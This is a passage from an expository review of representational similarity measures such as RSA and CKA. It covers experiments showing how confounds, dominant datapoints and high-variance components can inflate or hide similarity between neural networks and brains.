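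You et al. then weighted each shared link by how closely the two models agreed on its length. At one setting, where a 10% mismatch reduces a link's weight to 0.39, the scores fell to 39% of their unweighted values for neighbours and 35% for trees. Some decline was inevitable because the weights can only lower a score. It is more informative that requiring closer agreement on length also flattened the trend with model size for both neighbours and trees. They concluded that models converge at both scales on which stimuli are related, but much less on the distances between them.

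Stretching a model's distances without changing their order can lower CKA, even though it leaves every neighbour list and spanning tree unchanged. To test whether this explains the mismatch between models, Shi and colleagues took 136 pairs of vision and language models and looked for an increasing function that turns one model's squared distances into the other's. Beyond a simple rescaling and shift, the best such function explained a median of about 0.1% of the mismatch or less, so the order of distances also differs between the models.

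The spanning tree may also be less global than it appears. If no two distances are equal, it contains the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbour. In the four-picture example, the trees of systems A and B share the links cat–dog and car–truck but differ in the link that joins the animals to the vehicles. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but their overlap showed no clear trend with model size.

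## Comparisons of brains and models

Neuroscientists cannot inspect the connections of a living visual cortex as they can a network's weights, so they often use RSA to judge whether the two process images alike. In 2016, Cichy and colleagues reported that the dissimilarity matrices of object-recognition networks corresponded to those of human visual cortex. They inferred that the demands of recognising objects give rise to the brain's hierarchy of visual representations. The stimuli can support this claim about shared computation only if they would have revealed a difference in computation.

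### The mimic effect and the modulation effect

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of inference in four experiments with systems they knew to differ. They describe two effects. In the mimic effect, features vary together in the stimuli, so systems that use different features get a high RSA score. In the modulation effect, the score for the same two systems changes with the test stimuli. The earlier example with shape, colour and texture produces both effects in theory. Dujmović and colleagues asked whether they also occur in deep networks and with recordings from monkeys and people.

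An ordinary confound only has to predict the category, as asphalt in an image predicts a vehicle. To raise an RSA score across many categories, a feature must also reproduce the distances between them. Dujmović and colleagues call such a feature a second-order confound. Suppose one system registers only how glossy an object is and another registers only its overall shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both gloss and shape, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both, so the distances between these objects are similar in the two systems.

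### Two functions and two stimulus sets

The simplest experiment has no networks. Each stimulus is a point in a plane, and the researchers chose the function that each system applies to it. In one system, the similarity of two stimuli depends only on the straight-line distance between the points (an RBF kernel). In the other, it depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin (a cosine kernel). Each stimulus set has 100 points, half of them scattered around one centre and half around another:

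| Stimulus set | Centres | Distance between centres | Angle between centres | Correlation of the two systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and bicycles | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 76° | high |
| Dogs and aeroplanes | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 0° | low |

The centres are equally far apart in both sets. But the dogs and aeroplanes lie in the same direction from the origin, so the system that registers angles can't separate them.

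Suppose the stimuli are birds and bicycles, and each category forms a tight cluster in both the brain and the model. If each cluster were a single point, each system would have only two similarity values, one within clusters and one between them, and the correlation between the systems would be exactly 1. The same would be true of any two systems that distinguish birds from bicycles, however they do it. A high score on two tight clusters is therefore very weak evidence about how either system works. Adding categories gives more distances to match, but this does not necessarily make accidental agreement unlikely.

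### Networks that rely on one pixel

To test this, Dujmović and colleagues used VGG-16, a convolutional image-recognition network. They trained some copies to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others to classify the same photographs with one pixel altered. The position of that pixel indicated the category, so it was in one place in all photographs of dogs, for example, and in another in all photographs of ships.

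The researchers chose the positions to imitate the ordinary network. They measured the median correlation distance between each pair of categories in its last convolutional layer, then searched for ten image positions whose pairwise distances had a similar rank order. They kept random arrangements with a Spearman correlation above 0.70 and adjusted them until it exceeded 0.90. They also made arrangements with near-zero and negative correlations, ten of each kind.

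The networks trained with the pixel classified the altered test images perfectly but performed near chance on unaltered ones. The ordinary network did equally well on both. This is direct behavioural evidence that the networks used different features.

On unaltered photographs, all the pixel networks had low RSA scores with the ordinary network. When the test photographs included the pixel, the score depended on how the pixel positions were arranged. When the positions imitated the ordinary network's geometry, the score came close to the ceiling, which is the score between two ordinary networks. The uncorrelated arrangement scored much lower, and the negative one lower still. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a partial η² of 0.66 for the interaction between arrangement and test images,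 a large effect on a scale from 0 to 1.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that if the pixel networks had learned much the same representation as the ordinary one and differed only in their final classification layers, the uncorrelated and negative arrangements should have scored high too. A likelier explanation for the high score is that the last convolutional layer keeps a coarse map of the image, so pixels that lie close together evoke similar responses.

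The choice of test images also helped raise the score. Because photographs within a CIFAR-10 category evoke very different responses, the researchers used only the five images in each category that were closest to the category's average response. This reduces the variation within categories, so the score mostly reflects the 45 distances between pairs of categories. The score would probably be lower on randomly chosen photographs, because the ordinary network would respond differently to each dog while the pixel network would respond to all dogs in nearly the same way.

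### Monkey and human recordings

The remaining two experiments replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that responds to whole objects. Majaj and colleagues collected these recordings from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images in eight categories, including faces, chairs, fruits and boats. Dujmović and colleagues added a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to each image because the networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few images. As before, the patch positions followed the distances between categories in the target system, were unrelated to them, or ran opposite to them.

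Copies of VGG-16 that learned only from patched images relied entirely on the patch. When the patch positions followed the monkeys' geometry, these networks had about the same RSA score with monkey IT cortex as networks that had learned from ImageNet and then from the unpatched images (p = 0.38 for the difference). Networks trained with either of the other two arrangements scored lower, and without the patch all the scores were low. These scores use the 28 distances between eight categories. Over all pairs of individual images, the patch networks scored higher than the networks trained on natural images.

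The human data are fMRI responses to 92 images, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues used in 2008 to show a close match between human and monkey IT cortex. In both species, responses to animate and inanimate things differ more than responses to, for example, human bodies and human faces. For this comparison, the researchers chose the pixel's positions by hand to follow the hierarchy of the six categories, rather than fitting them to the recordings. They placed the positions for animate categories close together and far from the inanimate ones, and the positions for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. They made five such arrangements. They trained the networks on 818 images and tested them on the 92 that the people had seen.

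Networks trained with hierarchical positions matched human IT cortex about as well as networks trained on natural images did (p = 0.65 for the difference). Networks trained with random positions scored significantly lower, although the effect was smaller than in the other experiments (partial η² = 0.23). This is the most realistic of the four experiments, because many real features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other in colour, texture and shape, and they differ from ships in all three. Any of these features might therefore produce the broad pattern of distances in IT cortex.

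RSA ordinarily compares responses to the same images, but Dujmović and colleagues compared a network's responses to altered images with monkeys' and people's brain responses to the originals. Their result would carry over to a shared stimulus set if the brain ignored the patches. That is plausible for one small mark on a photograph, but it has not been tested with recordings.

Two networks that match a brain equally well can still differ from each other in representational geometry. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so two systems that each correlate at $r$ with a third may correlate with each other at as little as $2r^2-1$, which is −0.28 for $r=0.6$. The patch network and the ImageNet network could each match the monkeys equally well by reproducing different parts of the monkeys' geometry.

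### Confounds in real stimulus sets

The experiments show that a second-order confound can produce a high score, but not how often this happens. After the human experiment, the 2023 version of the preprint calls the error of inferring a shared mechanism probable, but its discussion of limitations says that the results can't establish whether existing datasets have such confounds. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), a short workshop paper that is the latest published version, argues that the confounds "likely exist" in datasets that researchers have used and still use. The hierarchy experiment makes this credible, but finding an actual confound in one of these datasets would be stronger evidence.

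In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used monkey data to examine Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict recorded neural responses. In a controlled experiment, they found that a good proportion of the prediction score came from the backgrounds of the images rather than from the objects. A network can therefore rank well as a model of object recognition partly because it and the monkeys' neurons both respond to backgrounds, which is a real similarity but not the one the benchmark's users have in mind. Because Brain-Score measures prediction, the finding doesn't establish how much of an RSA score on these images comes from backgrounds.

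*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) makes it less likely that the simplest kind of mimicry explains everything. It compared VGG-16 with human similarity judgements. The two similarity matrices correlated at 0.55 overall, and a few single dimensions correlated as highly as 0.80. It took 40 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in representational similarity with the human matrix, so the score doesn't come from one or two shared divisions such as animate against inanimate. Confounds could still contribute to the 0.55, but they would have to be much richer than the pixel positions in the experiments above, which vary along only two dimensions.

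### Real and artificial objects

The modulation effect can occur without planted pixels. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI responses to real-world and artificial objects to test whether any network fully captured the geometry of a brain area. Even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1 with noisy recordings, so the test is whether a network reaches the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score any model could reach given the noise and the differences between people. Researchers commonly estimate the ceiling by correlating each person's dissimilarity matrix with the average of the others'.

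For real-world objects, the networks fully captured the representations at lower levels of the visual system but not at higher levels. For artificial objects, they did not fully capture the representations at either level. These results varied little with the networks' architecture or training, and adding recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into earlier processing, did not change them. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam consider the result for artificial objects particularly important because the brain processes both kinds of object with the same neural circuits. A network that performed the same computation as those circuits should match the brain equally well for both.

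A network trained on photographs has learned nothing about artificial shapes, so its poor match to the brain on those shapes may be due to its narrow training rather than to a different way of processing familiar objects. This would still be a difference between the systems, since people cope with unfamiliar shapes, but it wouldn't imply that the agreement on real-world objects was accidental.

Later work found a difference in how brains and networks combine objects. When two objects appear together, the response in the higher visual areas of primates is close to the average of the responses to each object alone. For objects $a$ and $b$,

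$$r(a,b)\approx\frac{r(a)+r(b)}{2}$$

In the primate brain, the response to a pair of objects is close to the average of the responses to each object shown alone. Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain and convolutional neural networks*, confirmed this for single fMRI voxels and for patterns of voxels in the human lateral occipital area, and concluded that convolutional networks represent pairs differently. This test needs no similarity score, because it checks whether a system follows a specific rule already known from the brain. Photographs of single objects could not have revealed the difference.

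On many other stimulus sets, very different networks match the brain about equally well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* used RSA to compare nine networks, ranging from 8 to 201 layers, to IT responses from 24 people. All nine did well once they were trained on object recognition and the researchers had reweighted their features to fit the brain data. Diaz and Alvarez (2025) used RSA without reweighting on 72 inanimate objects and report that AlexNet, a network from 2012, aligned with the visual cortex as well as the leading Brain-Score models did. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites a similar finding by Conwell and colleagues, in which the variety of a network's training images mattered more consistently than its architecture.

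The networks may tie in their similarity to the brain because they have all arrived at much the same representation as the brain, or because the stimuli are too easy to reveal their differences. More recordings of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, so researchers need stimuli that the networks represent differently.

### Stimuli that separate models

The correlation between two models' dissimilarity matrices limits what a brain experiment can show. If they correlate at $\rho$, and their RSA scores with a brain area are $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

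$$|r_1-r_2|\le\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

because the difference in scores is the overlap of the brain's standardised matrix with the difference between the models' standardised matrices. At $\rho=0.99$, the scores can differ by at most 0.14, whatever the brain's geometry is. Actual differences are usually much smaller, since the limit applies only when the brain's matrix lies exactly along the difference between the models. On stimuli for which $\rho$ is 0.5, the scores could differ by as much as 1. A researcher can compute $\rho$ before anyone enters the scanner and choose the stimuli accordingly.

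Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte applied this principle to recognition in 2020 with controversial stimuli, which are images that two models classify differently. To make an image that model A classifies as a 3 and model B as a 7, a computer starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to improve whichever of four conditions is least satisfied: A detects a 3, A detects no 7, B detects a 7, and B detects no 3. With ten digits, each pair of models has 90 possible conflicts. They made such images for handwritten digits and for the categories of CIFAR-10. People then judged how likely each digit or category was to be present, and the best model was the one that predicted their judgements most accurately.

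Competent classifiers mostly agree with one another and with people on ordinary test images, so those images hardly distinguish the models. The controversial images revealed differences in how well the models predicted human judgements. For digits, the best model learns a separate generative model of each digit and classifies a new image by how well each one can reproduce it. For CIFAR-10, the best model learns both to classify images and to model their distribution. Both did better than networks that learn only to assign labels, but neither fully explained the human judgements.

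In 2023, Golan and colleagues extended the method to nine language models, from simple word-sequence counts to transformers. They took a natural sentence and replaced words until one model assigned the new sentence a much lower probability than the original while another assigned it at least as high a probability. They also picked pairs of natural sentences that two models ranked differently. People then chose the sentence in each pair that they would be more likely to encounter. The rankings of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, matched people's choices most often, but it also clearly failed on some pairs, assigning a higher probability to the sentence that people found less likely.

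With controversial stimuli, unlike controlled experiments, researchers don't have to guess the confound beforehand. If one model uses gloss and another uses shape, a search for disagreement will tend to separate the two features. But the search can only expose differences between the models in the pool, so it will miss a shortcut that they all share. Both of Golan's studies compared outputs, so they are evidence about functional similarity. To apply the idea to RSA, researchers would search for stimuli on which the models' dissimilarity matrices differ, as entrants in the Red Team task of the Re-Align competition did with CKA, and then record brain responses to those stimuli.

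In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues searched for sets of sentences and images on which the representations of high-performing networks agreed strongly, and for sets on which they agreed weakly. They then compared the networks with human brain responses to each set. The networks matched the brain better on the high-agreement sets. The researchers take this as evidence that networks and brains converge on the same representations, and that disagreements between networks reflect features specific to each network.

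The result can also be read as a modulation effect. Competent systems tend to agree about stimuli that differ in a few obvious ways, such as dogs and cars, and the brain may agree with them. Agreement among networks would then be a sign of easy stimuli rather than a common computation. The brain's agreement with the networks is still informative, because the networks could have agreed on something that the brain does not represent. But to support convergence over shared prominent features, a study would need to hold those features fixed and show that the effect remains.

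### The defence of RSA

Dujmović and colleagues summarise an argument for comparing geometries by Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, who are among RSA's developers. The argument is that a geometry omits how a population spreads information over its neurons but retains the differences that a later stage can read out. Dujmović and colleagues accept that this is useful, but they object that the geometry also omits which properties of the stimuli produced it, which is usually what psychologists want to know.

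Some philosophers would deny that a comparison of geometry misses anything important. On a holistic view, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system, so two systems with the same geometry represent the world alike by definition. Paul Churchland defended such comparisons in the 1990s, and Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore criticized them. In one of their examples, one person represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, while another represents it as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same coordinates for both people, but they think different things about it. In 2022, Dujmović and colleagues wrote that their results posed no problem for a holist. By 2023 they had added that the modulation effect should concern holists too, because two systems with the same geometry on one stimulus set may have different geometries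 on another.

Users of RSA who aren't holists can reply that natural stimuli are the population they care about. If gloss and shape are correlated in the world, a score that reflects both correctly describes how the systems arrange natural stimuli. The pixel experiments partly support this reply, since the pixel networks relied on something absent from nature and every one of them scored low on unaltered photographs.

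But the reply only supports claims about geometry. Two systems could agree on all natural images yet compute different things, if they respond to different features that always occur together in those images. Experimental stimuli are also rarely a random sample of nature, and the bootstrap can't correct for that. The 92 images in the human experiment, for example, belong to six chosen categories. The results of Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam also suggest that a model that describes the brain well for real-world objects may describe it poorly for other objects that the same circuits process.

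Noise ceilings and comparisons between models also help guard against misleading similarity scores. A noise ceiling keeps researchers from blaming a model for a low score caused by noisy data, and Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam used one to show that something in the higher visual areas remained unexplained. But a model that only mimics the brain can still score close to the ceiling, as the pixel network did. Comparing models helps only if the stimuli produce different scores for them, and in the monkey and human experiments, a patch network and one trained on natural images would have received the same score.

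An early version of the paper, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, argues that RSA can be used to reject models, because any correct model of a brain's mechanism must reproduce its similarity structure, but that it may mislead researchers who use it to select one. However, with symmetric stimuli of the kind that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth studied, a model with the right computation might be rejected only because its neurons have different preferred directions from the animal's. Rejection is safest when a model fails on several stimulus sets without such symmetries, as the convolutional networks did with real and artificial objects.

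The strongest defence of RSA is that a confound is a fault in the experiment, not in the method. Dujmović and colleagues largely agree. They say their results don't discredit RSA, and they recommend testing on more varied datasets and running controlled experiments that manipulate a suspected feature. However, a natural photograph has far too many features to vary one at a time. They also think RSA works well when researchers build a dissimilarity matrix from an explicit hypothesis, such as that brightness alone determines the distances, and compare it with the data. Problems arise when the matrix comes from a complex system whose features nobody knows.

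This difficulty remains even with standard statistical precautions. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), for example, compares networks with human fMRI, monkey recordings and human similarity judgements, choosing the best layer on one set of stimuli and reporting its score on another. A layer therefore can't score well just because it happened to fit the stimuli used to choose it. But both sets come from the same dataset, so a confound that runs through the whole dataset affects both the choice of layer and the reported score. The paper finds that very coarse training objectives suffice for human-aligned representations. This result would be expected if broad categories dominated the scores, but also if coarse labels were enough for a network to learn generally useful features. Splitting the stimuli can't distinguish these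 explanations.

Dujmović and colleagues also advise combining RSA with other measures, including CKA and neural prediction. Agreement between measures suggests that a result doesn't depend on the choice of formula, but it may still depend on the stimuli, which all the measures share. Malhotra and Bowers also show that prediction scores have their own confounds. In *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, Ramirez (2026) objects more generally to treating convergent evidence as a principle that justifies such inferences. Disagreement between measures is also hard to interpret. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić (2024) argues that different similarity measures match up different mechanisms in networks and brains, and that nothing within RSA determines which of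 these mechanisms matter for recognising objects. Computing another score on the same stimuli usually doesn't help with either problem, but a new stimulus set can if the proposed mechanisms predict different responses to it.

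## High-variance directions: experiments that remove or control them

In the pixel experiments, a network could match a brain by reproducing a few large distances between categories, because CKA and RSA give the most weight to the directions in which responses vary most across the stimuli. Researchers have tested how much of a score depends on these directions by deleting components, leaving out the stimuli that produce the largest components, and training networks on features they defined.

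### CKA as a sum over pairs of components

Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal component of system $X$, and $\mu_j$ the variance along the $j$-th component of system $Y$. Let $c_{ij}$ be the correlation between these two components across the stimuli. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}^2\,\lambda_i\mu_j}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i^2\right)\left(\sum_j\mu_j^2\right)}}$$

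In the numerator, each pair of components, one from each system, contributes its squared correlation multiplied by the product of the two variances. In the four-picture example, the first components of systems A and B have variances of 16 and 8 (up to a common factor) and are perfectly correlated, so they contribute 128. The second components both have a variance of 4 and are uncorrelated, so they contribute nothing. If they were perfectly correlated too, they would contribute only 16.

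The example with shape, colour and texture gave all features equal strength. Suppose instead that the shape unit in each system responds $a$ times as strongly as the other unit. Shape then has variance $a^2$ and the other feature has variance 1. If colour and texture are uncorrelated in the stimulus set,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{a^4}{a^4+1}$$

This is 0.5 when $a=1$, 0.94 when $a=2$ and 0.988 when $a=3$, although one of the two features in each system is missing from the other. On the balanced set of eight stimuli, Pearson RSA rises from 0.30 to 0.985 as $a$ goes from 1 to 3. Spearman RSA rises only from 0.32 to 0.76. A stronger shape response doesn't raise it further, because the order of the distances is the same for every $a$ above 1.

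Unequal strengths can also hide a similarity. Suppose both systems encode shape and colour, with strengths 3 and 1 in system $X$ and 1 and 3 in system $Y$. The variances are 9 and 1 in $X$ and 1 and 9 in $Y$, so CKA is $(9\times1+1\times9)/(9^2+1^2)=18/82$, or about 0.22. Pearson RSA is only 0.05 on the balanced set. These scores are far lower than those of two systems that share half their features, even though $X$ and $Y$ share all of theirs and a linear readout could recover both features perfectly from either system.

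The formula also shows how little the small components matter. If one deletes all but the $k$ largest components of a system, the CKA between the original and the reduced copy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

Suppose a system has 1,000 components and the variance of the $i$-th is proportional to $1/i$. The ten largest components carry 39% of the variance, but a copy that keeps only those ten has a CKA of 0.97 with the original.

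### Dominant datapoints

When a network is large relative to its training set, long runs of consecutive layers often have a CKA close to 1 with one another, and each run appears as a bright block on a chart of the CKA between all pairs of layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found in 2021 that these blocks appear exactly where the layers share a first principal component that explains most of the variance. But the shared component was very different in copies of the network that started from different random weights, so it was unclear whether it reflected the images or chance effects of training.

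Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small group of images, which they call dominant datapoints. In ResNet-164, a deep image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10, most test images lay close together along the first component, but a few were orders of magnitude further out than the median. These few images shared a background color, which was blue in one copy of the network and white in another. The same images dominated throughout a block of layers, so those layers had nearly the same first component.

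To check that the background colour caused the strong responses, the researchers replaced each image with a plain one in the colour of its top-left pixel. Plain blue images evoked even stronger responses in the first copy than the photographs had, while plain white images evoked much weaker ones. The second copy showed the reverse.

They then removed the most dominant images from the test set and recomputed CKA. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three copies of ResNet-164 they examined, and in one copy removing 1% was enough. Deleting the first component while keeping all the images also weakened the blocks substantially. They computed these scores with the debiased estimator, so the inflation from having few stimuli can't explain the blocks.

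An invented example shows how 1% of the images can have this much influence. Of 10,000 images, 100 evoke a response of size 10 along one direction, and the other 9,900 evoke responses of size 1, spread evenly over 50 other directions. The 100 outlying images produce half of the total variance, all of it in a single direction. If two layers agree only about these 100 images, their CKA is 0.98, but if they agree about everything except which 100 images are outliers, it is about 0.02. A single stimulus can have a similar effect if its response is extreme enough, and one method for manipulating CKA relies on this.

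Nguyen and colleagues don't regard the blocks as noise, because background colour is a real property of the images and the layers do pass it on. But the removal experiment shows that a CKA near 1 between two layers in a block is very weak evidence that they represent the other 90% of the images similarly. Removing the dominant images also changes the stimulus set, and these images differ from one copy of a network to the next, so a researcher would have to exclude the dominant images of every copy to compare them fairly.

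Switching from a linear kernel to an RBF or cosine kernel weakened the blocks but did not remove the effect of dominant images, which influenced the results with every kernel the researchers tried. Removing those images eliminated the blocks each time. The blocks also depended on the test images. They remained when the researchers tested CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images or on CIFAR-100, but images of tissue samples produced a very different pattern.

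During training, the researchers penalised any layer whose first component accounted for more than 20% of its variance. This eliminated the blocks with no loss of accuracy, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose slightly. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also reduced the blocks. The researchers caution that such changes to training may have other effects on a network. They studied mainly large networks trained on small datasets, so the findings may not apply to networks trained on very large, varied ones.

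A few components may also account for much of the pattern of CKA in language models. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, measured how similar each layer is to its neighbours. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2, the first component hardly changed from layer to layer. CKA was low where the second and third components changed, but it did not follow the similarity of the top ten components taken together. Across layers, the rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the top three components was between 0.86 and 0.95 on four collections of text. On a fifth, a set of instructions called Alpaca, it was only 0.41, and the top four components gave a better match (0.79). These correlations are weaker evidence than a removal experiment, but they suggest that the number of influential components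 depends on the stimuli.

### Deleting the smallest components

CKA largely ignores the small components, which would be harmless if they carried no useful information. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this with BERT, a language model whose layers have 768 units. They deleted the components of its last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to judge from the remaining responses whether a sentence was positive or negative. With all components present, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

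To judge when a similarity score had changed by a meaningful amount, the researchers used the average distance between copies of BERT trained from different random weights as a threshold. They recorded how much they could delete from a layer before its distance from the original exceeded this threshold. They compared CKA with Procrustes distance and with projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation.

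| Measure | Components deleted at the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

As components were deleted, the damaged layer's CKA similarity to the original layer stayed higher than that of an intact layer from another copy of BERT until only about 23 components were left. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The choice of random weights, by contrast, has only a small effect on what a probe can read out.

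Because the threshold is a choice, Ding and colleagues also ran a test without one. They made 14 versions of each of ten BERT models, with between 0 and 767 components deleted, and measured how far each version was from the one with the best probe accuracy. The rank correlation between this distance and the difference in accuracy was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA. CKA therefore reflects the loss of information, but less closely than the other two.

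RSA between human brains is at least as insensitive to small components. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) used fMRI responses to photographs of natural scenes, recorded from 12,000 to 18,000 voxels per person. Reducing one person's responses to the ten largest principal components barely changed the RSA score between two people, whether the score used Pearson or Spearman correlation. Rank correlation limited the influence of a strong feature in the shape example, but not here.

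The discarded components could have been measurement noise, which RSA scores should not reflect. To test this, Gauthaman and colleagues used some of the images to find the rotation that best aligned two people's responses, then measured how much variance the aligned dimensions shared on the remaining images. They found shared variance across more than two orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions, far beyond the first ten. The dataset limited the range they could detect, since only 766 images had been seen at least twice by every participant. When they shuffled the images, the shared variance averaged zero.

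Two people's visual cortices have much more in common than their RSA score reflects. A model could therefore get about the same RSA score against one person's cortex as another person's cortex does, while reproducing only ten dimensions of it. Similarly, synthetic data optimised for a high CKA acquire the largest components first and can score well before they contain the smaller ones.

### Networks trained on known features

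Deletion shows which components determine a score, but not what those components encode or whether the network needs them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) therefore trained networks to compute features the researchers had defined. In the simplest experiment, each input is a list of 32 zeros and ones, and the network has two outputs. The easy output copies one of the numbers. The hard output indicates whether the sum of four other numbers is odd, which cannot be predicted from any three of them. The two features are statistically independent, and each determines exactly one output. After training, the network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

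The researchers measured how strongly the network represented a feature by predicting the units' responses from the feature's value and calculating the share of variance explained. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. If each feature lies along a single direction, the spectral formula gives a shared easy feature about 100 times as much weight as a shared hard one.

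The hard feature accounted for little of the variance even though the output depended on it. Shifting the responses along the direction that encodes the hard feature flipped the hard output but not the easy one. Flipping the hard output took a smaller shift than flipping the easy one, as expected for a feature with less variance. But with only the two largest principal components, the hard output was no better than chance, while the easy one remained perfect. The hard output needed at least four components.

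The researchers then trained many networks on different pairs of features, with five random starts per pair, and compared them using RSA with Euclidean distances. Two networks that computed the same pair of hard features were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy features. If RSA measured shared computation, networks that computed the same two features would have had the highest scores. Cosine distances gave much the same result.

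Lampinen and colleagues also compared networks that compute both an easy and a hard feature with networks that compute only one of them. The networks that compute both closely resembled those that compute only the easy feature and were very different from those that compute only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature weren't very similar even to one another.

Easy features account for more variance than hard ones partly because networks learn them first, and an easy feature's variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap also arises because there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on by detecting "either" and excluding "both", or by detecting each of the two acceptable cases separately. These methods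 produce different intermediate responses, and no linear transformation turns one set into the other. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard feature first and counted all the variance related to its inputs, however the network computed the feature.

The second cause complicates the claim that RSA is wrong about these networks, because two networks may give the same hard output by different intermediate steps. A low score between them could then reflect a real difference in computation. This can't justify the high score between a hard network and an easy one, though, since the easy network doesn't compute the hard feature at all. The most similar easy networks used the same inputs as the hard ones, so the high score probably comes from traces of those inputs in the hard networks' responses.

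Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference comes from the stimulus set alone, because the test data had the same proportions as the training data. A yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.25 if half of the stimuli have it and 0.09 if a tenth of them do, so the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance even if a network responded equally strongly to both. Testing the same networks on a set in which both features are equally common would show how much of the difference comes from training.

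Networks do not always devote the most variance to easy features. In experiments with images of coloured, textured shapes, ordinary convolutional networks devoted the most variance to colour, the feature they learned fastest. ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, devoted the most variance to shape, which they learned slowest. That preference reversed when the images contained three objects and the network made yes-or-no judgements about them. In the simple networks, a common training algorithm combined with dropout, which randomly silences units during training, produced a slight preference for hard features by the end. In all these cases, a feature's share of variance need not match its importance for the output, and the feature with the largest share is not necessarily the easiest.

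Lampinen and colleagues also apply their findings to noise ceilings based on agreement between people. In their comparison, a network that computed several easy features matched the networks that computed hard features better than those networks matched one another, so it would have passed such a ceiling without being able to do the hard tasks. If people represent some features in incompatible ways, the ceiling will count those features as noise.

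### Whitening and reweighting

One obvious remedy is to rescale every principal component to the same variance before computing the score. This is called whitening. All the variances in the spectral formula become equal, so for two systems with the same number of components, CKA becomes the average squared canonical correlation. Procrustes distance is a compromise, since a component's influence on it grows with the variance rather than with the square of the variance. For comparison with CKA, it can be expressed as an overlap, which is 1 minus half the squared distance between two representations of unit size:

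| Pair of systems | Linear CKA | Procrustes overlap | CKA after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape shared and three times as strong, colour in one and texture in the other | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Same two features, strengths of 3 and 1 swapped | 0.22 | 0.60 | 1 |

Only whitening puts the two pairs in the order that their shared features suggest, but these systems have no noise. Suppose a researcher records one system twice. Both recordings contain the same two features, with variances of 9 and 1, plus 98 directions of weak noise, each with a variance of 0.01. The noise is different in each recording. The CKA between the recordings is above 0.999. Whitening makes the noise directions as large as the two features, so with many stimuli the score drops to 0.02. With as many units as stimuli, whitening instead makes the score too high, because any two whitened representations then match perfectly,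 as Kornblith and colleagues proved.

The noise correction used in Mahalanobis distance shrinks the noisiest directions. This is nearly the opposite of whitening, which enlarges every low-variance direction, including those that contain only noise.

*Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022) describes two partial solutions to the sensitivity of canonical correlation analysis to small disturbances. SVCCA discards the smallest components first, and PWCCA gives more weight to the more important correlations. PWCCA still had a serious weakness in tests by Ding and colleagues. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random initializations than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA could distinguish the seventh layer from layers three steps away even across initializations.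 Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization mainly affects the unimportant components, to which measures based on canonical correlation may give too much weight. CKA's insensitivity to small components, which kept it from detecting the deletions, is thus an advantage when those components differ for unimportant reasons.

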